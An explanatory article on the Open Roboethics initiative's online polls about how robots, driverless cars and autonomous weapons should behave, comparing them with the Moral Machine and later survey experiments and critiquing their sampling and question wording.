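# The Open Roboethics initiative and the debate over polling the public on machine ethics

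## ORi's open polls on robots, driverless cars and weapons

The Open Roboethics initiative (ORi) is a Canadian think tank that polled the public between 2012 and 2016 on how robots should behave. Its field, roboethics, is the study of how people should design, use and regulate robots, including how robots should behave towards people. AJung Moon, then a graduate student in mechanical engineering at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, founded the group in 2012. Its members asked questions online about delivery robots, care robots, driverless cars and autonomous weapons (weapons that decide to use lethal force without human intervention), and published the answers so that designers and governments could take them into account. The polls were small and open to anyone who came across them. People still disagree about how much such answers should count in deciding what a machine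 will do.

Moon and four colleagues, Ergun Calisgan, Fiorella Operto, Gianmarco Veruggio and Machiel Van der Loos, presented the plan in April 2012 at We Robot, a conference on robots and the law at the University of Miami. The programme lists their talk as work in progress on an online community for "accelerated policy and design change". UBC Alumni Magazine's *Yesterday's Tomorrow* traces ORi's origin to that meeting. Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, and Shalaleh Rismani worked on the polls with Moon. According to the group's *About Us* page, the three became directors when it incorporated as a non-profit in 2017. It has since taken the name Open Roboethics Institute.

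In *What should a robot do?* (2014), Moon argued for asking people how robots should behave. The article appeared on Robohub, the robotics news site that also ran ORi's reader polls. She argued that the answer depends on whom you ask and on the cultural and religious beliefs that shaped their values. Yet people with different values share offices and streets every day without constant conflict because they follow common norms, and researchers can look for those norms by asking. ORi therefore wanted to involve "stakeholders" in the design process, by which Moon meant industry, government policymakers, users and academic experts. This group was narrower than the general public, but by the time of its weapons survey in 2015, ORi was referring to the public at large.

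### Votes with reasons attached

The method is older than ORi. Moon had already worked with Van der Loos and Peter Danielson, an ethicist at UBC, on *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 2011), which appeared online in late 2011 and in print in 2012. The survey used a platform called N-Reasons, which grew out of a concern that the experts who write the scenarios for ordinary ethics surveys also frame them, and so steer the answers. On N-Reasons, respondents answer Yes, No or Neutral and must give a reason, either by writing a new one or by voting for one that an earlier respondent wrote. As the list grows, fewer people add to it, and eventually nearly everyone votes for an existing reason. The researchers took this levelling off as a sign that they had gathered a sufficient set of reasons, though not necessarily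 all of them.

About 300 people took part. The researchers recruited them through blogs, Facebook groups and mailing lists, and ran separate copies of the survey for experts, laypeople and a mixed group. The groups gave broadly similar answers.

The paper concentrates on three of the nine poll questions. Asked whether remote-controlled Predator drones should carry lethal weapons in combat, 35% of respondents said yes and 53% said no. Only 9% supported developing fully autonomous armed Predators, and 81% opposed it. The third question concerned a Japanese robot that helps to bathe old people, and 66% favoured robots taking over some physical care, with 7% against. Moon and her co-authors concluded that people judge a robot partly by how much autonomy it has, and that the acceptable amount varies with the job. The reasons respondents gave support this conclusion. Opponents of the remote-controlled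 drone worried most that distance would make killing too easy for the operator. For the autonomous drone, the most common objections were that nobody could answer for its mistakes (32% of the No answers), that it would not work reliably (28%) and that humans should always make life-and-death decisions (25%). The drop from 35% to 9% does not isolate the effect of autonomy on opinion, because the drone questions came in a fixed order and one was about arming an existing aircraft while the other was about developing a new one.

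Respondents' reasons also showed when they were rejecting the dilemma itself. In a version of the trolley problem, ORi asked whether a robot should turn a driverless train onto a side track. The largest group, 44%, answered Neutral, and their most popular reason was that the train should have sensors that make it stop for obstacles. The most popular reason for answering No was similar, that the robot should stop the train. A count of votes alone would have recorded these people as undecided or opposed.

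Moon and colleagues acknowledged that they had reached only English speakers with internet access who chose to take part. They defended this by arguing that people who spend time on such questions have some stake in them. But their conclusion presents the results as "current public opinion worldwide", a claim that a sample of 300 volunteers from mailing lists cannot support.

### Programming a robot from a survey

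ORi's pilot project went further and programmed a robot with the answers. The researchers deliberately chose an everyday situation, in which a robot delivering mail needs an elevator that it cannot share with a person, and somebody is already there. They created twelve scenarios by varying whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was waiting outside or already riding, and whether the person was empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair.

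For each scenario, respondents ranked four behaviours by how appropriate they were. The robot could yield and take the next elevator, stand there and do nothing, tell the person to get out because it had urgent mail, or explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry. The team used these rankings to identify the most and least appropriate behaviour in each scenario. They then trained a learning program by trial and error, giving it the largest reward for choosing the top-ranked behaviour and the largest penalty for choosing the bottom-ranked one, until it chose the top-ranked behaviour every time. Finally, the team loaded the result onto a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage. The robot had to recognise which of the twelve scenarios it was in and act accordingly.

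In all twelve scenarios, the top choice depended only on the urgency of the mail. The PR2 was to start a conversation if the mail was urgent and yield if it was ordinary, whoever the person was and wherever they stood. Moon used the wheelchair in the opening of her article to show how delicate such decisions can be, but it did not change the top choice.

Robohub reports that eight people answered the survey and calls the study a pilot. It showed that survey answers can shape a robot's behaviour, but it gives little evidence of what people in general want from robots in elevators. On its project page, *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?*, the Open Roboethics Institute (ORi) told readers that their input "directly affects how a robot behaves". This was true in a narrow sense, but a programmer could have typed in the twelve situations and their preferred responses by hand.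 Moon drew a more interesting lesson from the popularity of the dialogue option, suggesting that designers should perhaps spend less effort on fixed principles and more on robots that can negotiate. The idea has some merit, but asking people whether they are in a hurry only postpones the decision, because the robot still needs to know what to do if they say yes.

### Reader polls on driverless cars and care robots

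In June 2014, Millar's *An ethical dilemma*, published on Robohub, introduced a wider audience to what he called the Tunnel Problem. In this scenario, you are alone in a driverless car on a narrow mountain road. A child trips and falls in front of a tunnel entrance, and the car can either drive on and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

Millar was more interested in who should choose the answer than in which answer is right. He held that there is no obviously correct answer, so a designer who programs one in is imposing a personal moral choice on everyone who buys the car. Doctors do not decide for patients whether to undergo chemotherapy or accept resuscitation, and doing so without consent is called paternalism in medical ethics. Millar argued by analogy that drivers should often decide tunnel-like cases for themselves, and that designers should ask for their preferences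 when the stakes are serious enough to justify the trouble. The analogy is imperfect because the passenger in the tunnel, unlike a patient refusing treatment, is deciding about a child's life as well as their own.

ORi polled its readers on the dilemma, asking what the car should do and who should decide how it responds. Just over 110 people answered, 93 men and 20 women. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reported that 64% would have the car drive on and kill the child, and 36% would have it swerve. Nearly half found the choice easy, with similar shares on both sides (47% of those who would drive on, 51% of those who would swerve), so the split did not come from people guessing at a baffling question. On who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% manufacturers or designers.

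The written reasons, which ORi sorted and published a week later in Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), show how differently people had understood the problem. Among those who would drive on:

- 32% blamed the child for being in the road.
- 20% said that a car owes its first duty to its passenger, some of them because they had paid for it.
- 13% simply preferred to live.
- Another 13% made an argument about consequences: if cars do not protect their passengers, fewer people will buy them, and society will lose the safety gains that driverless cars promise.

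Among those on the other side, 36% gave altruistic reasons, typically that they would always put a child's life before their own, and 14% said the child had more years ahead. Another 11% thought that anyone who gets into such a car accepts the risk. Some again rejected the scenario, with 14% of this group saying the car should be able to slow down in time.

Those who wanted the passenger to decide mostly cited freedom (55% of their reasons). Those who preferred lawmakers cited impartiality, democratic legitimacy and the need for all cars to follow the same rules. Those who trusted manufacturers did so mainly for their technical expertise, but they made up only 12% of the sample, or about fourteen people, which is too few for percentages within the group to mean much.

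Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the respondents to this poll were self-selected. Millar's article may also have influenced the 44% figure, because it linked to the poll and some respondents came directly from its argument that drivers should decide. The most reliable finding is that respondents disagreed. ORi's members sensibly concluded that whoever programs the cars cannot ignore the people who would rather swerve.

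A month later ORi ran a poll with more answer options, based on a puzzle from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A driverless car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably do less harm, but it would punish someone for being careful. According to Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014), 2% chose the rider with the helmet and 10% the rider without. The most popular answer, with 45%, was that the car should brake and do nothing else, which leaves the outcome to chance. Another 3% wanted the car to use a random number generator, and 30% said that it should not be able to detect helmets.

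ORi added the first two of these figures together and said that almost half of its participants favoured chance. This conclusion may have been too hasty, because most people think a car should brake in an emergency, and someone could choose braking without wanting to leave the outcome to chance. Only 3% chose the option that was clearly about randomness. The results do show that few people wanted the car to choose a victim by type when they had an alternative. The pattern was similar but weaker for a choice between an SUV and a compact car, where 37% wanted the car only to brake and 20% were willing to have it hit the SUV.

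Yet in the same poll 52% endorsed a general rule of minimising overall harm to pedestrians and passengers by spreading it out. A car could hardly follow that rule without the information that most respondents did not want it to use. The rule of protecting passengers at pedestrians' expense got 13%, whereas a few weeks earlier 64% of respondents to Robohub's poll on the Tunnel Problem had chosen to save the passenger. ORi's members noticed both contrasts and said they needed to look further. Part of the explanation is surely that the Tunnel Problem offered no compromise and asked readers to imagine themselves as the passenger.

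ORi published two polls on care robots in early 2015, and one showed the same kind of inconsistency. In it, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking, orders her robot to fetch a drink. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reported that more than three quarters of the 325 respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if Emma owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else owned it. Yet when ORi asked outright whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly. In the other poll, on how much contact old people should have with robot caregivers, 48% would leave it to the old person's preference and only 2% wanted a regulator to set the amount. Robohub's *Robot caregivers* (2015), the write-up of that poll, noted that most of the respondents were roboticists or had some connection with robotics,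 which bears on all of these reader polls.

### The 2015 weapons survey

ORi tried to reach beyond that readership with its largest project, prompted by a series of United Nations meetings in Geneva on autonomous weapons. It justified the project by citing the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that covers situations for which no treaty rule exists. The clause is named after Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, who introduced it in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Martens Clause* explains that people caught up in war then keep a minimum of protection from established custom and from "the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". ORi interpreted "the dictates of public conscience" as allowing the public a say on new weapons, but acknowledged that legal scholars disagree about the phrase's meaning.

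The survey opened in April 2015, days before one of the Geneva meetings. In Robohub's *Should robots make life/death decisions?* (2015), ORi invited readers to take it and share the link. Volunteers translated it, and by November there were 14 language versions, two of them in Chinese. ORi's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) says these cover all major spoken languages, though the list omits Hindi, Bengali and Japanese. By November, 1,002 people from 54 countries had responded. Their average age was 34, and 11% of those who finished the survey had served in the military.

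The six main questions compared autonomous weapons with remotely operated weapons, where a person at a distance decides whether to use lethal force. ORi repeated the definitions alongside the questions and partly randomised the order of the questions.

| Question | Responses | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| In a war, would you support your country using autonomous over remotely operated weapons? | 1,000 | 71% would not |
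| Would you rather be under attack by autonomous than by remotely operated weapons? | 1,002 | 60% would rather face remotely operated ones |
| If certain types are to be banned internationally, which should be? | 957 | 67% all types, 14% none |
| What is the main reason for supporting autonomous weapons? | 923 | 32% no valid reason, 18% sparing soldiers physical harm |
| What is the main reason for rejecting them? | 924 | 34% humans should always make life-and-death decisions, 20% doubts about reliability |
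| Should anyone develop or use them? | 915 | 56% neither develop nor use |

ORi took the lists of reasons from what people had written in the earlier N-Reasons survey. Respondents now had to pick one. The principle that humans should always decide about life and death came first. It had come third among the objections to the autonomous Predator.

ORi also reported that 85% of participants opposed using autonomous weapons for offensive purposes, but it did not ask about this separately. The figure combines the 56% who rejected the weapons altogether with the 29% who would allow their development, either for defence only or on condition that nobody ever used them. The 67% who would ban every type were answering a question that assumed some sort of ban, and such wording can affect results. The finding that 71% would have their own country use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous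 ones is more reliable, because the question named both alternatives and explained the difference.

Five countries supplied more than half of the thousand respondents: the United States (203), Canada (167), South Korea (100), Mexico (63) and the United Kingdom (50). The other 49 countries shared about 420, fewer than nine each on average. ORi acknowledged this on its release page, *2015 Report* (2015), stating that it "did not collect representative number of responses from all 54 countries" and attributing the reluctance about autonomous weapons to "our respondents". The university's press office was less careful. In *Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned* (2015), UBC News described the same figures as public opinion and the view of most people. Four days later, Moon presented the survey to government delegates in Geneva.

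## The Moral Machine compared with ORi's polls

A year after ORi's poll on the Tunnel Problem, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked a similar question and varied the number of lives at stake. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published in June 2016. They recruited about 1,900 US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

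In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, the researchers varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred, and only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single person. This case is closest to the Tunnel Problem, where 36% of ORi's respondents wanted the car to swerve. The difference between 23% and 36% means little, since ORi's pedestrian was a child and the two groups of respondents had little in common. But because approval depended on how many people would be saved, many of the respondents who wanted ORi's car to drive on might have wanted it to swerve for ten children. ORi's question could not show this because it involved only one child.

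The researchers also asked what people would buy. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car that always protected its passengers was 50. For a car that would sacrifice the respondent and a family member to save more people, it was 19, although respondents still rated that sacrifice as moral. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma because people think everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each would rather ride in one that does not. The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone, but respondents disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers concluded that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the switch to safer cars. About nine people in ORi's poll had made a similar argument. The surveys added figures to that argument, but what people say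 they would buy is weak evidence of what they will do when nobody yet sells the product.

### How the Moral Machine worked

The Moral Machine began as a companion to these surveys. It went online on 23 June 2016, the day *Science* published them, and crashed half an hour later under the traffic. Its builders, Awad and Dsouza, recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to be shared. It reached the front page of Reddit twice that October, and popular YouTubers filmed themselves playing it.

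Each dilemma shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. In one picture the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills another. The visitor clicks on the preferred outcome, with no third option and no uncertainty about who will die. Bigman and Gray (2020) challenged the lack of a third option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*.

Visitors play in sessions of 13 dilemmas. The software fills each group with one to five characters from a set of twenty, which includes a baby in a stroller, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the dilemmas test six factors, two for each:

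- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- younger or older people
- women or men
- fit or overweight people
- people of higher or lower social status

The remaining dilemma mixes characters entirely at random. The software also varies three factors in every dilemma: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

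In the Tunnel Problem, the victim is young, on foot, arguably at fault and directly in the car's path, so a vote to drive on could be a response to any of these traits. ORi could only find out which ones mattered by asking people for their reasons. The Moral Machine varies such traits randomly and independently over millions of dilemmas, which lets researchers separate their effects.

### What the 2018 results mean

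By December 2017, about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (*Nature*, 2018). Their main measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is the change in a character's chance of survival when one trait changes, averaged over everything else that varied.

For age the AMCE was 0.49, which means the younger group's chance of being spared was 0.49 higher than the older group's. Exactly one of the two groups survives in every age dilemma, so their chances add up to 1, and the younger group's chance must be (1 + 0.49) / 2, or 0.745. Respondents therefore spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. This does not mean that 49% of respondents favoured the young, or that 75% did. The same figure would result if three quarters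 of people always chose the young or if everybody did so three times out of four.

The "young" characters in the Moral Machine are sometimes ordinary adults. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that the age dilemmas set children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly.

The size of an AMCE also depends on which dilemmas the designers include. The main results leave out dilemmas between similar groups, such as children against children, in which each side survives half the time whatever visitors think about age. The supplement estimates that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects for age and four other factors. The younger group's survival rate would fall to about 62%, halfway between 74.5% and 50%, and the older group's would rise to 38%. The AMCE would drop to about 0.25, although nobody's views had changed. AMCEs are therefore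 good for comparing factors within one design, but they don't reliably measure how strongly people feel in absolute terms.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents had a moderate preference for people crossing legally. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of higher status. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, and they favoured staying on course over swerving by a margin of 0.06, or about 53% to 47%. When the researchers compared single characters with an ordinary adult, a girl's chance of survival was 15 points higher, and a criminal's was lower than a dog's.

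The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their sets of AMCEs were. They found three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan) and a Southern one (Latin America, with France and some places under French influence). Respondents in the Eastern cluster favoured the young much less strongly than others did, while those in the Southern cluster favoured them more strongly. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

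These are differences of degree. Shariff told Scientific American, for *Survey Polls the World*, that people in no country preferred older people to younger ones on average. The project's website makes this easy to miss, because it rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these scores to test robots controlled by language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Japan's score for sparing the larger group is 0.00 and that of the United States is 0.68. Japan's zero means that its respondents' preference for saving more lives was the weakest of 117 countries. It does not show that they were indifferent to how many people died.

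### What each project asked

| | ORi's Tunnel Problem poll (2014) | Social dilemma surveys (2015) | Moral Machine (2016–2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 113 | About 1,900 | About 2.3 million |
| Recruitment | Readers who chose to answer | Paid US workers on Mechanical Turk | Visitors who chose to play |
| Main question | Kill the child or the passenger? | Is the sacrifice moral, and would you buy the car? | Which of two groups should die? |
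| Written reasons | Yes | No | No |
| Who should decide | Passenger, lawmakers or manufacturers | Only whether government should require the sacrifice | Not asked |

The Moral Machine was far larger than ORi's polls and far better at separating one factor from another, but ORi learned more from each respondent. Awad and Dsouza describe Reddit users asking why the car could not just stop. When ORi's respondents made that objection, ORi counted it and published it with the results. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no way to record it, so a person who thought the dilemma absurd still contributed 13 decisions that looked like anyone else's. The site did let people indicate how much each factor had mattered to them, but the 2018 article did not analyse those answers.

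The Moral Machine's only question was "What should the self-driving car do?", so it also did not measure opinion on who should decide. Someone may choose to save the child on the screen and still object to a law requiring cars to look for children. Respondents in the earlier social dilemma surveys similarly praised a sacrifice that they did not want the government to require. The 75% figure for the young therefore does not measure support for a rule. ORi did ask who should decide, and its respondents split mainly between the passenger and lawmakers. Lawmakers had significant support among people under 45 and none among older respondents, though in a poll of 113 that contrast may reflect the answers of only a few people.

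ORi's other car polls covered more ordinary decisions. According to Robohub's *If drinking and driving, ride the car that doesn't need your input* (2014), 52% of respondents opposed letting children ride alone in a driverless car, while 67% would allow it for old people without a licence and 58% for people who are legally blind. In another poll, *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?*, Moon, Bassani and colleagues found that most respondents would blame the manufacturer if a car broke the speed limit. Regulators have to settle questions like these before they let anyone use the cars. Whether a runaway car should spare an athlete or an executive is much less relevant to their work. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, told Scientific American that the Moral Machine's scenarios were plausible, "but just barely".

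The two projects also differed in how they meant to use the answers. ORi wanted designers to use them, and had programmed a robot to follow its elevator survey. Awad and Dsouza write that they never proposed training real cars on Moral Machine data and only wanted to start a conversation that would include the public, industry, legislators and philosophers. The *Nature* article is more ambitious in places, calling the three strongest preferences possible "building blocks" for a universal machine ethics and looking forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once people have agreed on them. Rahwan's project page, *Moral Machine*, also lists a 2018 paper he co-wrote with Awad, Dsouza and others on a voting-based system for ethical decision-making, so some of the team were at least exploring how a machine might turn votes into choices, as ORi had done on a much smaller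 scale.

### Why a larger sample does not cure self-selection

Visitors chose to play the Moral Machine, just as readers chose to answer ORi's polls. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not remove the bias that comes from participants selecting themselves.

Random error comes from chance in who ends up in a sample. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p among n randomly chosen people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). For ORi's Tunnel Problem poll (p = 0.64, n = 113), it is about nine percentage points. With 2.3 million people, it would be a negligible 0.06 of a point.

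Bias comes from a systematic difference between people who take part and people who do not. Suppose half of a population are enthusiasts for driverless cars. Some rule for how the cars should behave is favoured by 70% of the enthusiasts and 50% of everyone else, so true support is 60%. If 90% of the people who answer a poll are enthusiasts, the poll will tend to show 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50, or 68%, however many people answer it. The error of eight points is the excess of enthusiasts in the sample (40 points) multiplied by the difference in opinion between the two groups (20 points).

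A large sample can mislead an incautious reader more than a small one. With 100 respondents, the poll's result would be 68% with a margin of error of nine points, a range that just includes the true figure. With a million respondents, the margin would be a tenth of a point, and the range would exclude the true figure.

The Moral Machine's visitors were unusual. According to the study's *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018), only about 586,000 gave usable demographic information. Of those, 27% were women, and the most common age was 18. ORi's sample was even less balanced, at 18% women. Traits that nobody recorded may matter more, such as enjoying moral puzzles or following the YouTubers who played the game. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (2019), Sivill also asked whether people playing a game took it seriously and what happened when they got bored. She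 used data from a laboratory driving study instead. Boredom seems to be a manageable problem, because the Moral Machine's results barely change from the first dilemma in a session to the thirteenth, or when the analysis includes only each person's first complete session. It is harder to check whether players meant the choices they made.

### How far the authors' defence goes

Awad and colleagues acknowledged the problem and offered several replies. The most direct was to reweight the American answers to match the US population. They divided respondents by age, sex, income and education into 300 cells, such as young women with degrees and middle incomes. They had data for 280 of these, and the missing cells covered less than 4% of the census data. They then gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented cells and less to those from overrepresented ones. The strongest preferences hardly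 changed. Only the preference between pedestrians and passengers changed much, and that choice is the closest to the Tunnel Problem.

This is good evidence that the shortage of women and older people did not produce the main American results. The outcome was also likely, because the researchers had found that men and women, young and old, rich and poor all leaned the same way on every factor. But reweighting assumes that the people in each demographic group who played resemble those who did not. If enthusiasts in the example above made up half of each age and sex group but 90% of its respondents, reweighting by age and sex would leave the estimate at 68%. To correct it, a researcher would have to know which respondents were enthusiasts and what share of the population enthusiasts make up. The researchers concede in the supplement that reweighting cannot establish what representative samples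 would have shown, and that it would have to be repeated for each of the other 129 countries.

The authors' other main argument is that the results fit what researchers already knew about cultures. The clusters resemble an established map of world values. The more a country differs culturally from the United States on the World Values Survey, the more its Moral Machine answers tend to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). People clicking at random would not produce such patterns, so the data contain real information about differences between countries.

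They are much weaker evidence of how strong any preference is within a country. If young male gamers everywhere favour children by ten points more than their compatriots do, every country's figure is ten points too high, but the correlations don't change. Selection could also differ from place to place. Where few people have internet access, those who play may be richer and better educated than most of their neighbours, so some of the apparent difference between national cultures could come from who got online.

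The supplement also suggests treating the visitors as the population that matters, since keen users of technology are likely to be the first to buy driverless cars. That reasoning might suit a market study, but it doesn't suit a question about pedestrians, because people who will never buy such a car will still have to cross the road in front of one. The authors warned that policymakers "should not embrace our data as the final word on societal preferences", and their defence gives no reason to ignore that warning.

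*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reused the Moral Machine data to fit a new set of preference weights for each of 137 countries, and treated every country as one voter. This stops countries with many players from dominating, but it gives Luxembourg as much weight as India, an objection that Awad and colleagues had foreseen. Each country's vote also depends on the people who chose to play there.

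Others use the data as a standard for AI, a trend described in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026). For example, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far their AMCEs lie from the 2018 human averages. A good score means that a model's judgments are close to those of visitors to a viral website, whose views may differ from the wider public's. Checking whether they do would require new respondents recruited to match a population. Awad and colleagues thought that testing nine factors this way in hundreds of countries would be close to impossible, but testing one or two factors in a single country would take only a few thousand people.

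## Experiments on wording and answer options

A representative sample shows how the public answers one particular question. To learn whether a different version of the question would change the answers, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns respondents to versions.

Bigman and Gray ran an experiment on answer options in April 2019. They suspected that the Moral Machine had found a preference for unequal treatment because it gave visitors no option to treat people equally. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain through an online panel, matched the samples to each country by age, gender and ethnicity (older people remained slightly underrepresented), and excluded 647 who failed attention checks. The survey had eight short questions, each about a single difference between two groups. In one version, 1,129 people had to say which group a driverless car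 should kill to save the other. The remaining 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally.

People who were not offered the third answer, equal treatment, leaned the same way as the Moral Machine's visitors. When they had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save the women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions, including the one about children and elderly people, where about 80% picked it. The exception was the question about saving more people or fewer.

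The 87.7% figure for saving women is a product of how the question was asked. When sex is the only difference between the options, someone who slightly prefers saving women gives the same answer as someone who feels strongly about it, so a slight preference looks like near-unanimity. In the Moral Machine, where several things varied at once, the preference for women was one of the weaker ones.

Bigman and Gray also ran two smaller studies. To check whether people had liked the third answer only because it did not mention killing, they gave 843 Americans a blunter version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law. In the other study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow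 on the road, and 89.9% preferred the one that ignored personal features and considered only factors like the number of people at risk. This result is less informative than it looks because participants also faced a forced choice here. The other car considered age, gender and status together, so anyone who wanted a car to favour children but not the rich had to reject it.

Bigman and Gray argue that forced choices may not show what the public wants. If the Moral Machine had made its visitors choose between black and white people, they point out, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

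### The Moral Machine team's reply

The Moral Machine team replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They granted that visitors had no way to say outright that a trait should not count, but argued that visitors could have ignored it. Every dilemma varied at least two things, so a person who thought age irrelevant could have decided by whether the car stayed on course. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished. The statistical reasoning is correct, but this would have been demanding for visitors, who would have had to come up with the idea of ignoring the most conspicuous difference between two pictures and then do so consistently.

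Their criticism of the wording is stronger. The first two answers in Bigman and Gray's main study had the car "kill" somebody, while the third had it treat lives "equally". The same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. The team noticed that the blunter third answer in the second study had reduced support for equality, whose share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Some of that drop may be due to a change of respondents, since the first study used matched samples from two countries and the second used American workers on Mechanical Turk. Even with the blunter wording, more than 80% chose equality for gender, fitness and status, so the missing word "kill" cannot explain those results.

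The team also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after the 13 dilemmas. It had nine sliders, one for each factor, which visitors could drag towards the side they favoured or leave in the middle to treat both sides alike. Of the people who saw the page, 585,531 (over 99%) moved at least one slider. Their settings showed the same strong preferences as the dilemmas for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equality. The team found a clear gap only for social status, where visitors had tended to save people of higher status in the dilemmas but then indicated on the slider that status should not matter.

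The software started each slider at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. Some agreement between the two measures was therefore built in. The team repeated the analysis using only sliders that people had actually moved and found similar results. This helps, but a person who moves a slider only slightly is still partly following its starting point.

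The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both sets of data show that people want a car to save more lives, and that most do not want it to consider gender, fitness or status when they have the option to say so. Bigman and Gray established the latter with better samples and proper randomisation, and the slider data support it. Answers about obeying the law depend on the wording. The main disagreement is over age. Four in five of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equality, while the slider users mostly favoured the young. Nobody has established which result is closer to public opinion, and a manufacturer who cited the Moral Machine's result on age as a public mandate would be ignoring the conflicting evidence.

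In ORi's 2014 poll on the two motorcyclists, most readers also avoided choosing a victim by type when they had other answers available. Because Bigman and Gray assigned participants at random, their experiment shows that the extra answer caused the change.

### Whether people repeat their own answers

The Moral Machine team also suggested that the two methods may disagree because people have no settled preference to report. People may hold several inconsistent preferences, and each method may draw out a different one.

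A simpler check is to ask people the same question more than once. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, repeating the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks. Participants answered the controversial cases inconsistently around 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

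Instability of this size has a limited effect on a poll's totals. Suppose 80% of people usually favour a rule, and each person has a 15% chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer. The poll will then show 71% in favour (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 15%), which is still a majority. The effect is more serious if a designer uses a single answer to set each person's car, as Millar's argument for letting drivers decide seems to require, because about one owner in seven would get a setting they would usually reject. ORi asked each respondent each question only once, so its data cannot show how many would have answered differently a week later.

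### Carpenter and Horowitz on autonomous weapons

Researchers had a similar dispute over public opinion on autonomous weapons. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, used YouGov to survey 1,000 Americans about these weapons, with a sample matched to the population by age, race, income, politics and other traits. She reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* that 55% opposed the weapons, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed, while 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. A majority (53%) supported the new campaign to ban them.

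Critics had accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots". To test this, Carpenter asked half her respondents about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". She also referred to the campaign either by a neutral description or by its real name. The labels made almost no difference. This refutes the accusation only as it applies to labels in survey questions. It provides little evidence about the effect of years of campaigning, which every respondent could have encountered before the survey. Both versions of the first question also explained that the weapons would fire without a human in the loop, which may have alarmed respondents whatever the label.

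Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Opponents most often said that machines cannot match human judgment of a situation, and many who had answered "not sure" turned out to lean towards caution. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. But Carpenter (2013) reported in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* that opposition was highest among active-duty personnel, although a sample of 1,000 can have included only a few of them.

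Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, followed up on Carpenter's survey in *Research & Politics* in early 2016. Some of his respondents answered a plain question about autonomous weapons, much like Carpenter's. Others first read about a use for the weapons, either protecting American personnel on ships and bases or attacking, and were told whether the weapons would do this better than the alternatives. Opposition fell when respondents were told that the weapons would protect troops better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual", and that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience, which the Martens Clause invokes.

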